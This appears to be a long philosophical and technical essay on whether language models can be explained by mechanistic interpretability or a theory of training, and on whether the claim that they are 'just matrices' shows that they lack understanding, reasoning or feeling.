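These replies support the programme more strongly than its current results do. They make it reasonable to keep looking for a theory, but do not show that one exists for networks as complicated as today's language models.

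### Finding the parts of one model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the parts of a trained network and work out what each one does. Their results include the decoded addition networks and the circles for days of the week. Simon and colleagues compare this work to biology and their own programme to physics. They add a third level, psychology, for a model's abilities, personality and goals, and note that the three roughly match Marr's levels.

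They admit that a mathematical theory of training will be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". People train networks to tell dogs from cats in photographs because nobody can write down a formula for doing it from the pixels. A law about average loss cannot replace studying how a particular model responds to pictures of ears.

They criticise mechanistic interpretability for being largely qualitative and relying on human judgement. Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a mechanistic description. They also tend to assume that features are directions in the activations, that each feature is in an identifiable part of the network, that only a few features matter for any given input, and that complicated mechanisms consist of simpler ones. The circles and helices show that the first assumption is too strict. Beckmann and Queloz, who are more favourable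 to the field, call it "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has many interesting results but little agreement on a framework for them.

According to Simon and colleagues, some researchers in the field want a full theory of what networks do, while others mostly want interventions that work in particular cases. The microprocessor study is a warning for the second group, because it shows that an intervention can reliably stop one behaviour while the obvious interpretation of it is wrong. Disabling certain transistors stopped only *Donkey Kong* from running, but it would be a mistake to conclude that those transistors were specific to that game.

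The two programmes answer different questions, so the weaknesses of one are not evidence for the other. Interpretability researchers found waves in networks trained on modular addition, and theorists then worked out why gradient descent finds them. A theory of training could in turn show when features are directions, which interpretability researchers now have to check case by case.

### "Giant inscrutable matrices"

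Some people see the same description as a reason for worry instead of reassurance. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who warn of the dangers of AI call language models "giant inscrutable matrices", meaning that nobody can check what such a system will do. Some of them conclude that engineers should build AI in a way that is easier to understand.

A common reply is that the task, not the matrices, makes a network hard to understand. Any system that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 would need to represent much of what people write about, so it would be hard to understand in any form. Matrices may even be the easiest form to study. A researcher can read or change any weight in a language model and repeat the calculation exactly, whereas biological neurons fire at irregular times and measuring the strength of a single connection can be a major undertaking. People who make this reply also object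 to the word "inscrutable", because how hard something is to understand depends partly on the observer. For example, astronomers had only long tables of planetary positions until Kepler found his laws in them.

The reply agrees with Lillicrap and Kording about the complexity of the world, and it is probably right about factual knowledge, but that complexity cannot explain all of the difficulty. The rule for addition modulo 113 takes one sentence to state, yet working out how a small transformer follows it took a lot of skilled manual work. That difficulty came from the form in which training had stored a simple method. The exact rewritings of networks support the same conclusion, since a short formula and a long table can describe the same function, but the formula is much easier to understand.

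The comparison with astronomy is also limited because engineers can choose how to build an AI system, while Kepler could not redesign the planets. They could, for example, separate the part that stores knowledge from the part that chooses actions, and limit what passes between them. The stored knowledge might still be as complicated as the world, but the rules for using it might be easier to check. Whether such a system could match current language models is an open question. There is some reason for doubt, since networks trained as a whole have repeatedly outperformed systems that people designed piece by piece.

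The evidence also does not justify calling the matrices "inscrutable". Researchers have interpreted some of them and have not shown that the rest are uninterpretable. They do not know whether they can interpret all of them, though, and someone who has to decide now whether a model is safe cannot rely on explanations that do not yet exist.

### Four descriptions compared

The ratings below are rough judgements of how well each description helps people predict what a network will do, predict the effects of a change, and avoid working through enormous detail.

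| Description | Prediction | Intervention | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix list, with the code and tokens | Strong: exact for any input, but only by running the model | Strong for changes to the finished model, one trial at a time; weak for changes to training | Weak: 810 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Training recipe | Partial: which abilities are likely to appear, but not how one model performs them | Partial: changes to data, loss or architecture, usually after an experiment | Strong for the code, weak for the data |
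| Statistical law | Strong for averages such as the loss; weak for single answers | Partial: changes to size, compute or step size | Strong: often a single formula |
| Decoded method | Strong for a few small tasks; partial for single abilities of large models | Strong where researchers have confirmed the method by editing the network | Strong for single tasks; nobody has one for a whole language model |

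## From "just matrices" to "no understanding"

People who call a language model "just matrices" are often less interested in explaining it than in denying that it has a mind. They start from the fact that it multiplies matrices and conclude that it does not understand, reason or feel. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument is:

1. A language model's operations are matrix multiplications with simple nonlinear steps in between.
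2. None of these operations understands, reasons or feels.
3. If none of a system's operations understands, reasons or feels, the system does not either.
4. Therefore, a language model does not understand, reason or feel.

Premise 1 is accurate, and hardly anyone would dispute premise 2, since multiplying 7 by 3 takes no understanding. The argument depends on premise 3, the step from the operations to the whole system. Many properties can belong to a whole system without belonging to any of its parts. The small network that computes the absolute difference between two numbers does so even though no single step in it does. Other properties, such as weight, do follow premise 3's rule, since a machine whose parts weigh nothing also weighs nothing. Anyone who relies on premise 3 therefore has to argue that understanding is more like weight than like computing a difference, and the phrase "just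 matrices" doesn't provide that argument.

### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner call this mistake the redescription fallacy. Critics commit it when they deny that a system could model some cognitive capacity simply because its operations can be described in less abstract, more deflating terms, such as "linear algebra" or "next-token prediction". By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is just hammers striking strings.

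They accept that such an argument can be valid if it comes with evidence that this kind of system inherently cannot have the capacity. One example is the proof that no stack of matrices can compute XOR. Nobody has a comparable proof about understanding, which is not defined as exactly as XOR.

Pointing out the fallacy does not show that models understand anything. Millière and Buckner treat it as a hypothesis for evidence to refute that a language model resembles Blockhead, a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. Blockhead holds a conversation by looking up a suitable stored reply to anything a questioner might say. Philosophers generally agree that it would not be intelligent, however well it talked. Millière and Buckner argue that language models can recite training text but can also blend its patterns into something new. Their argument is supported by the limited capacity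 of the weights, which probably cannot store all of a large model's training text.

### Unnecessary or impossible

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) sort arguments of this kind by what they are meant to show. Superfluity arguments are meant to show that mental states are unnecessary for explaining what a model does. Exclusion arguments are meant to show that mental states cannot be the explanation, because the model lacks something they require. Either kind can start from how the model was trained or from how it works.

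| Starting point | Superfluity | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Models report feelings because their training text describes feelings, so there is no need to suppose that they have any | Models write coherently, but they never learned language by exchanging thoughts with a listener, and understanding requires that |
| Mechanism | Models seem to assert things because they predict tokens, so there is no need to suppose that they have beliefs | Models avoid "pain" in a game, but their outputs come from disembodied matrix multiplications, and only a system with a body can feel pain |

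A superfluity argument succeeds only if the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the debunking explanation is the better one.

Explanations at different levels are often compatible. Nerve signals explain why someone reached for a glass, and so does thirst. Some philosophers think that a complete physical explanation leaves nothing for a mental one to explain. A critic who uses this argument against models has to apply it to people too, or explain why the two cases differ. Predicting tokens is also compatible with reasoning. One way to predict the next token after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is to draw the inference.

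Reports of feelings are different. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training on human descriptions of experience plausibly explains such reports completely, and that this explanation competes with the one that the model is conscious. A model would learn to write these reports whether or not it felt anything. This is a strong superfluity argument, but it relies on what the training text contains rather than on the model being made of matrices.

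To meet the second condition, critics usually say their explanation is simpler. Simplicity decides between explanations only if they are otherwise equally good, and Grzankowski and colleagues object that the matrix account is uninformative. It applies to any output, so it does not predict any particular behaviour.

They give the example of a model that passes a Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the model has to say where Sally will look for it. If the model passed because it can keep track of what others believe, it should also pass false-belief tests that look quite different. If it passed by matching surface patterns, small changes in the wording should make it fail. The model multiplies matrices in either case, so that description is compatible with both results.

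This complaint is fair when applied to the bare phrase "just matrices", but not to the full list of weights. An informative explanation can also be wrong. If the model fails the varied tests, the claim that it keeps track of beliefs loses support, because that claim predicted the model would pass.

### Brains as "just" ion channels

Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, agrees that the inference is a fallacy and gives two quick replies. By the same reasoning, computers do not really do linear algebra, because underneath they consist of logic gates, and the people who make the argument are only "sloshing chemicals around".

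The second reply applies the same reasoning to people. Ion channels, the pores that let charged particles in and out of nerve cells, don't understand anything. If premise 3 were true, people wouldn't understand anything either. But people do understand some things, so premise 3 is false and the bare inference fails.

But the parity reply establishes nothing further. Kidney cells also have ion channels, but kidneys don't understand anything. Understanding depends on how the parts are organised, and the reply gives no reason to think that a language model is organised in the way a brain is.

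*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, extends the comparison to several levels. Evolution shaped how brains learn, much as companies design how AIs learn. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, which the essay calls a close but not exact analogue of predicting tokens. Both processes produce models of the world, which rest on strange low-level representations. Evolution selected brains for reproduction, but someone solving an equation isn't thinking about it. Similarly, a network trained to predict tokens need not work by looking up word frequencies.

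This is a good answer to people who infer what a model does from what its developers trained it to do. It is weaker as evidence that the two kinds of system are alike, since a spam filter also has designers, a training objective and learned internal states. The essay concedes that the algorithms of brains and AIs will differ, and that some of the differences may be important.

### Searle's rule book

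The best-known argument against machine understanding is older than language models and does not depend on matrices. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, he follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back, and they take his answers for a Chinese speaker's. Yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program consists of rules about the form of symbols, or syntax, and syntax alone does not give symbols meaning.

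The argument gives a reason for premise 3. A program's operations respond only to the form of the symbols, however a programmer arranges them, so in Searle's view no arrangement could produce understanding. This applies to every program, whether it multiplies matrices or applies written rules of grammar.

A common answer is that Searle is only one part of the system. Nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese, and any understanding would belong to the whole system of Searle, the rules and his notes. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still understand no Chinese. His critics answered that he would then be running a second system whose abilities he did not share.

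The scale of a real language model also makes the intuition less reliable. Computing one token with Llama 3.1 405B takes about 810 billion operations. At one operation per second, the person in the room would need about 26,000 years per token, and it is hard to judge whether such a long process would involve understanding.

Searle also answered the parity reply, arguing that brains produce minds through their particular causal powers, and that simulating a brain no more produces a mind than simulating a storm makes anything wet. But some simulations do produce what they simulate. A network that simulates addition modulo 113 really does add. The dispute is therefore about whether understanding is more like addition, which a simulation can produce, or like wetness, which it can't. The answer may be different for feeling.

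### Form without grounding

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the narrower argument that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They defined meaning as the relation between linguistic expressions and what people intend to communicate with them. Training text contains only the expressions, which they called form. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps a cable that two people on separate islands use to exchange messages, and it learns to predict the messages well enough to impersonate one of them. The other person is then attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to.

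*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their view as the claim that a system trained on form alone cannot learn meaning, however large it is. The book also describes the symbol-grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad set out in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, because each definition leads only to more Chinese. At some point, symbols have to connect with something outside language, such as perception or action.

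This argument adds a claim about the training data to the phrase "just matrices". The claim would not apply to a network made of the same matrices but trained with a camera and a robot arm. It also applies less directly to many current models, whose training includes images or feedback on their answers. Grzankowski and colleagues note that training on estimates of human preferences may lead a model to represent what people want. They also argue that a model may learn to represent people's intentions simply because this helps it predict what they write. These are possibilities rather than findings, but critics who say that such learning cannot happen need to show why.

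Hilary Putnam, who also wrote about the square peg, gave the related example of an ant that crawls across sand and leaves a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The line is not a picture of Churchill, because the ant has never seen him and did not mean to draw him. The parallel with language models is imperfect, because Churchill had no influence on the ant's path, but he did influence the texts about him that a model learns from. Philosophers disagree about whether this connection, through other people's words, is enough for the model's own words to refer to him.

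An experiment with the board game Othello bears on how much a network can learn from form. Beckmann and Queloz describe Othello-GPT, a transformer that researchers trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier ones, such as "E3, D3, C5". The researchers never gave it the rules or showed it a board. They trained 64 probes, one for each square, to predict from the network's activations whether the square was empty, held a disc belonging to the player about to move, or held an opponent's disc. The probes were almost always right. When the researchers edited the activations to change the state of a square, the network predicted moves that fitted the altered board.

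So a network trained on form alone can build a usable model of the situation it describes. But Othello has exact rules and only 64 squares. According to preliminary work that Beckmann and Queloz cite, the network may also build its map from many local rules, some of which apply only after a move on one particular square. Bender and Koller could reply that the network has a structure that matches a board but still does not know that its symbols refer to a board. That reply is consistent with their definition of meaning. The result is stronger evidence against the claim that such networks have no model of the world at all.

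### Bodies and feelings

The argument from embodiment is that pain, and perhaps all feeling, requires a body. Saying "it only multiplies matrices" adds nothing to that argument. A robot has a body, and its control system can multiply matrices too, while a chatbot built without matrix multiplication would still lack a body, as a language model does.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that language models are disembodied, but note that researchers still dispute whether consciousness requires embodiment. Lacking a body is a more plausible reason to deny that models feel than to deny that they reason, since the validity of an inference does not depend on the reasoner having a body. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It credits current models with considerable functional understanding in limited areas, such as generalising systematically and reasoning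 in several steps. But it argues that they lack the embodiment, continuous learning and stable internal state that would support human, experiential understanding.

The three verbs in the original conclusion therefore need separate arguments. On one account, a belief is an internal state with a certain content and the right effects on behaviour, and a language model might have such states. Consciousness requires much more. Grzankowski and colleagues defend only what they call modest inflationism, which allows cautious talk of a model's beliefs, desires or knowledge but not of its experiences. They admit that undemanding accounts of belief may not fully explain human belief. Two of the four researchers work at Google, which sells language models.

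### What mistakes and architecture can show

Sceptics can also point to models' mistakes. If a student does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests, the teacher should suspect that the student memorised the answers. Likewise, when a model solves a problem but fails a slightly altered version, it may lack the ability it seemed to have. Unlike the matrix account, this argument makes predictions.

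But failures can have causes other than a lack of understanding. Models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens and not as letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. In an old riddle, a surgeon cannot operate on a boy because "that boy is my son", and the intended answer is that the surgeon is his mother. In 2024, models still gave that answer to altered versions in which the mother had died in the crash or the surgeon was explicitly male. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Such parallels make a single mistake weak evidence, though Grzankowski and colleagues do not claim that they settle anything. A broad pattern of failures on altered problems would still count against a model.

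Klein bases a different sceptical argument on the format in which transformers hold information. He classifies formats by the operations they allow and by what those operations leave unchanged. A set has no order, so it can't be sorted. A list puts its elements in one order, and a graph can contain more structure than any single order. In "the keys to the cabinet are missing", for example, the verb agrees with "keys" rather than the nearer "cabinet" because of how the phrases fit together. Klein takes from cognitive science the premise that people process language with formats richer than a list. He argues that the vectors passed from block to block in a transformer support a list-like format at best, so models must produce language by different means than people do.

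This is the kind of evidence that Millière and Buckner ask for, because it concerns what a particular architecture can and cannot do. It is limited, since Klein considers only very simple models and archived the paper as a draft he wasn't fully satisfied with. Millière and Buckner also cite work in which networks that were trained long after they reached high accuracy developed more tree-like computations and got better at tasks that require hierarchical rules. Klein could answer that a format can carry information about a tree without having the structure of one. He doesn't think his conclusion is very deflating, because he sees language as partly a technology for producing more language, and thinks models have learned to use it in their own way.

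### Signs of understanding inside a model

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. They sort the evidence from inside networks into three levels. At the first level, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. At the second, it connects things into facts and tracks changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. At the third, it has principled understanding, which they find in the networks that add modulo 113.

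Their main example of the first level is a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in different descriptions across several languages. Only the bridge itself produced the strongest responses. When researchers held the direction at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what physical form it had, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

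A sceptic can object that any system that predicts text efficiently will contain quantities that correlate with things in the world, and that a correlation is not a concept. Beckmann and Queloz reply that this direction also affects what the model writes and helps it answer correctly. They add that training selects internal states for their effects, which may give those states a function and so make it possible for them to be wrong.

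The case depends heavily on their definition of understanding. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience, or direct contact with the world, can accept all these experiments and still reject the conclusion. The experiments are much harder to reconcile with the view that models only count which words tend to follow each other.

The same research shows that models often reach answers in ways that people would not. To add 36 and 59, a Claude 3.5 model combined a rough estimate of about 92 with separate calculations showing that the sum ended in 5 and in 95. Researchers studying syllogisms found a mechanism that handled the logic correctly, but other mechanisms, which responded to how plausible the sentences were, overrode it. An answer alone therefore does not prove whether a model has a sound method or used one. Philosophers have often treated relying on few principles as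 a sign of deep understanding. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that people need to rely on few principles because their working memory is small, and that a machine may not need to.

### The dispute in 2026

Sceptics writing in 2026 have good arguments that do not mention matrices. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys several of them. Goddu and colleagues deny that current models have genuine beliefs or understanding, because the models generate language without a grounded grasp of meaning or truth. Van Rooij and Guest call AI systems "decoys" that may lead psychologists to mistake good performance on particular tasks for human-like cognition. The survey itself concludes that the evidence for human-like reasoning is insufficient, since studies have found limits to how well the models' performance carries over to other tasks.

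Recent successes have made this position harder to defend, but the question remains open. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) admits that putting "reasoning" in quotation marks can seem churlish after an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. It keeps the quotation marks anyway and calls the science "far from settled". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that there are good reasons to doubt whether models understand, but argues that many of the strongest objections to comparing them with humans rest on misconceptions about human cognition and AI.

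Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, reply to people who would speak only of "matrix multiplications". They accept that the mathematical description is correct, but object that it applies equally to a good diagnosis and a ludicrous one. A doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis needs to tell the two apart.

She could look at the model's record, but a score of 95 percent on a test may come from shortcuts that fail on her patient. She could look only at similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which she is trying to find out. So she has to ask whether the model responds to the causes of disease, whether it still succeeds when the details change, and whether its answers fit together. Philosophers have defined understanding by these features. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that deflationists reintroduce the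 concept of understanding under another name.

Their argument for these distinctions is convincing, but their argument for the word "understanding" is less so. Doctors trust blood tests because the error rates are known, without asking what the test understands. That works because a blood test does one narrow job under controlled conditions, whereas a model may face a case unlike any its testers tried. A deflationist can agree that doctors need to know how the model reached its answer, study its mechanisms to find out, and still decline to call a reliable mechanism "understanding".
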